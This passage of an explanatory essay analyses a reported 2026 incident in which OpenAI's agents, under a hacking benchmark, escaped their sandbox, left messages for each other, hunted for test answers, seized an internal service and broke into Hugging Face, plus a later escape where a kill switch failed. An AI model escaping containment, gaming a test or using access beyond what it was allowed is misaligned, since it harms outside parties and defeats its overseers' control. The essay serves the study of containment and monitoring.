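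Backups also limit the loss, by making deletions reversible. If a business adds 20 orders an hour and copies its database every hour, it loses at most about 20 orders to a deletion, plus the time it takes to restore the rest. This works only if the agent can't delete the backups too. Emails are harder to reverse, but delaying them by ten minutes gives the user a chance to cancel. Backups can't reverse a leak once a stranger has read the customer list.

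All of these limits rely on software that the agent can't get around. OpenAI's models got around theirs in July 2026.

### From a test to a break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The system turned out to be a group of agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox (unrelated to the regulatory kind), an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal research model did most of the damage. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

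OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, without the standing instructions that customers' versions receive, and without auto-review. OpenAI had a good reason for some of this, because testers can learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in messages to each other. The agents left these messages on a shared internal service meant for downloading software. Some of their searches led them to Hugging Face as a likely source of solutions.

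| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service, and around then an OpenAI team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it |
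| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

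Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, which a huge number of people download. According to OpenAI's later, more detailed account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from controlling a single server to having high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

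Accounts differ on how many other organisations were affected. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes attacks on Hugging Face and one other service, along with the use of login details that people had accidentally published. The difference may depend on whether using leaked login details counts as hacking.

### Nine days to find the source

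OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

It learned the answer almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in.

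At first, neither company could count this use against the right person. The agents reached Hugging Face through other people's accounts and services, so Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know whose it was. OpenAI had records of everything its agents did, but was unaware that there had been an attack.

The agents took a modest number of actions. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents spent about two and a half days inside and that investigators recovered roughly 17,600 of their actions. That is about five a minute. If each action took one request to a model, a programmer's coding agent could easily work at the same pace. The agents made more requests than that, because planning and failed attempts also required them, but a limit that let programmers work normally would not have been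 much of an obstacle.

### A user limit of zero

If N is the number of public users and H is the most harm per user, the N × H formula from Utah's prescribing trial gives zero for OpenAI's research model, because the model had no public users. The model still harmed another company. The formula missed that harm because it includes only harm from the uses it counts.

Counting the OpenAI staff instead gives a small N, but H has no known maximum when a single test can lead to a break-in at another company. Nobody at OpenAI claimed that keeping the model internal was an exposure cap, but staged release depends partly on the natural assumption that an unreleased model can't yet hurt anybody.

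In the Australian sandbox, a share can't change the rule that limits how many shares a firm may sell. At OpenAI, the boundary was software, and the agents' task was to find flaws in software. The card thieves had also removed a limit from the inside, but they first had to break in, while OpenAI's agents started inside and had many attempts.

Even a small chance of escape per run adds up over many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and OpenAI runs each of the 898 tasks ten times. The chance that at least one of the 8,980 runs gets out is then 99.99%. If each run also has to get past a second, independent barrier of the same strength, the chance falls to 0.9%. The agents' messages make this calculation less reliable, because a route that one agent finds becomes available to all of them. A flaw shared by both barriers would make it even less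 reliable. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now wants its controls to overlap without depending on each other.

A cap on how long the agents could work might have helped. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work on a task, the more likely the model was to probe the sandbox and join in the messages. Some of the agents had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy. Shorter runs would have made an escape less likely, but OpenAI would have learned less about what the model could do, which the test was meant to measure.

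### Was this just bad security?

A sceptic could reply that the incident reveals far more about OpenAI than about AI. Staff saw warning signs in May but took no effective action, then saw more in June and let the test continue. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes the July repair as a band-aid and notes that OpenAI left a publicly known flaw unpatched for weeks. People also chose to switch off the safeguards and to restart the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

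OpenAI's later experiments support much of this. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software setup that customers' versions have, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

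The reply is probably right about this incident. Other companies have had comparable failures. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, reports that a Meta model hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access. This kind of failure also happens without AI, as when Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 warning emails.

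But a cap that works only when everyone does their job well gives a weaker assurance than the arithmetic of the Australian sandbox. The agents also used flaws nobody had known about, so patching every known flaw would not have been enough. A hundredfold reduction may still leave a good deal of risk. If 10% of runs had attacked other systems before the reduction (an invented figure), 0.1% would do so after it, or about nine of the 8,980 runs. And OpenAI can't always use those protections, because it has to test what its models can do without them.

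Training may make the problem worse. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around broken or missing tools, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. A firewall that was once adequate can become inadequate as models get better at finding weaknesses, even if the firewall itself hasn't changed.

### Training without the internet

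OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold, as it announced in August. On 20 September, another research model, working on a training task that involved searching, sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. This did far less harm than the July incident, but it tested the new defences.

The monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But stopping the job took about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

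OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, keeps them behind several layers of isolation, and monitors everything they produce. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

A central system called Control Room can stop research jobs, which need permission each time they ask a model for more output. When Control Room gets a halt order, it marks the job as stopped, and the job's next request for permission fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, jobs lose permission by default. This is a much better design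 than Knight Capital's position limit, which couldn't stop anything.

The 35 seconds begin with the halt order, which is not when the trouble begins. In the formula C + r × t, the stopping time is really

t = time to notice + time to decide + 35 seconds

OpenAI's August plan aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they had to pause the job. At the average pace of the Hugging Face break-in, the delays compare as follows.

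| How the job stops | Delay | Actions in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As on 20 September | about 2.5 hours | about 730 |
| Staff use the full hour, then order a halt | 1 hour and 35 seconds | about 300 |
| Immediate automatic halt order | 35 seconds | about 3 |

The automatic order matters more than the last few seconds. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the test.

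The pace can also be much higher. OpenAI mentions having 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent took one action a minute, they would take about 5,800 actions in 35 seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't retrieve data it has already sent or remove a program it has left running on someone else's server.

The rule against internet access covers research, but before a release OpenAI lets its staff use a model for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage, it relies less on isolation and more on the model's behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. An agent that shops for customers also needs the internet, so the strictest boundary applies only while the model is of no use to anyone outside the company.

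### How well the new limits have held up

OpenAI has used its strongest models to attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The first version of the stronger boundary therefore still had holes, though it is much better for OpenAI to find them than for a model in training to do so. Even if the next 1,000 attempts all fail, a success rate of 0.3% per attempt would still be plausible, and a large training run involves far more than 1,000 attempts.

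OpenAI also used new monitoring to replay a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. Replaying old cases is a reasonable first check, but it can't show how the monitoring would handle new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

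Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the 35-second figure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the models' behaviour in the July incident. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and publication.

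OpenAI also wants written safety evidence before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats that standard as an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that previous tests didn't cover.
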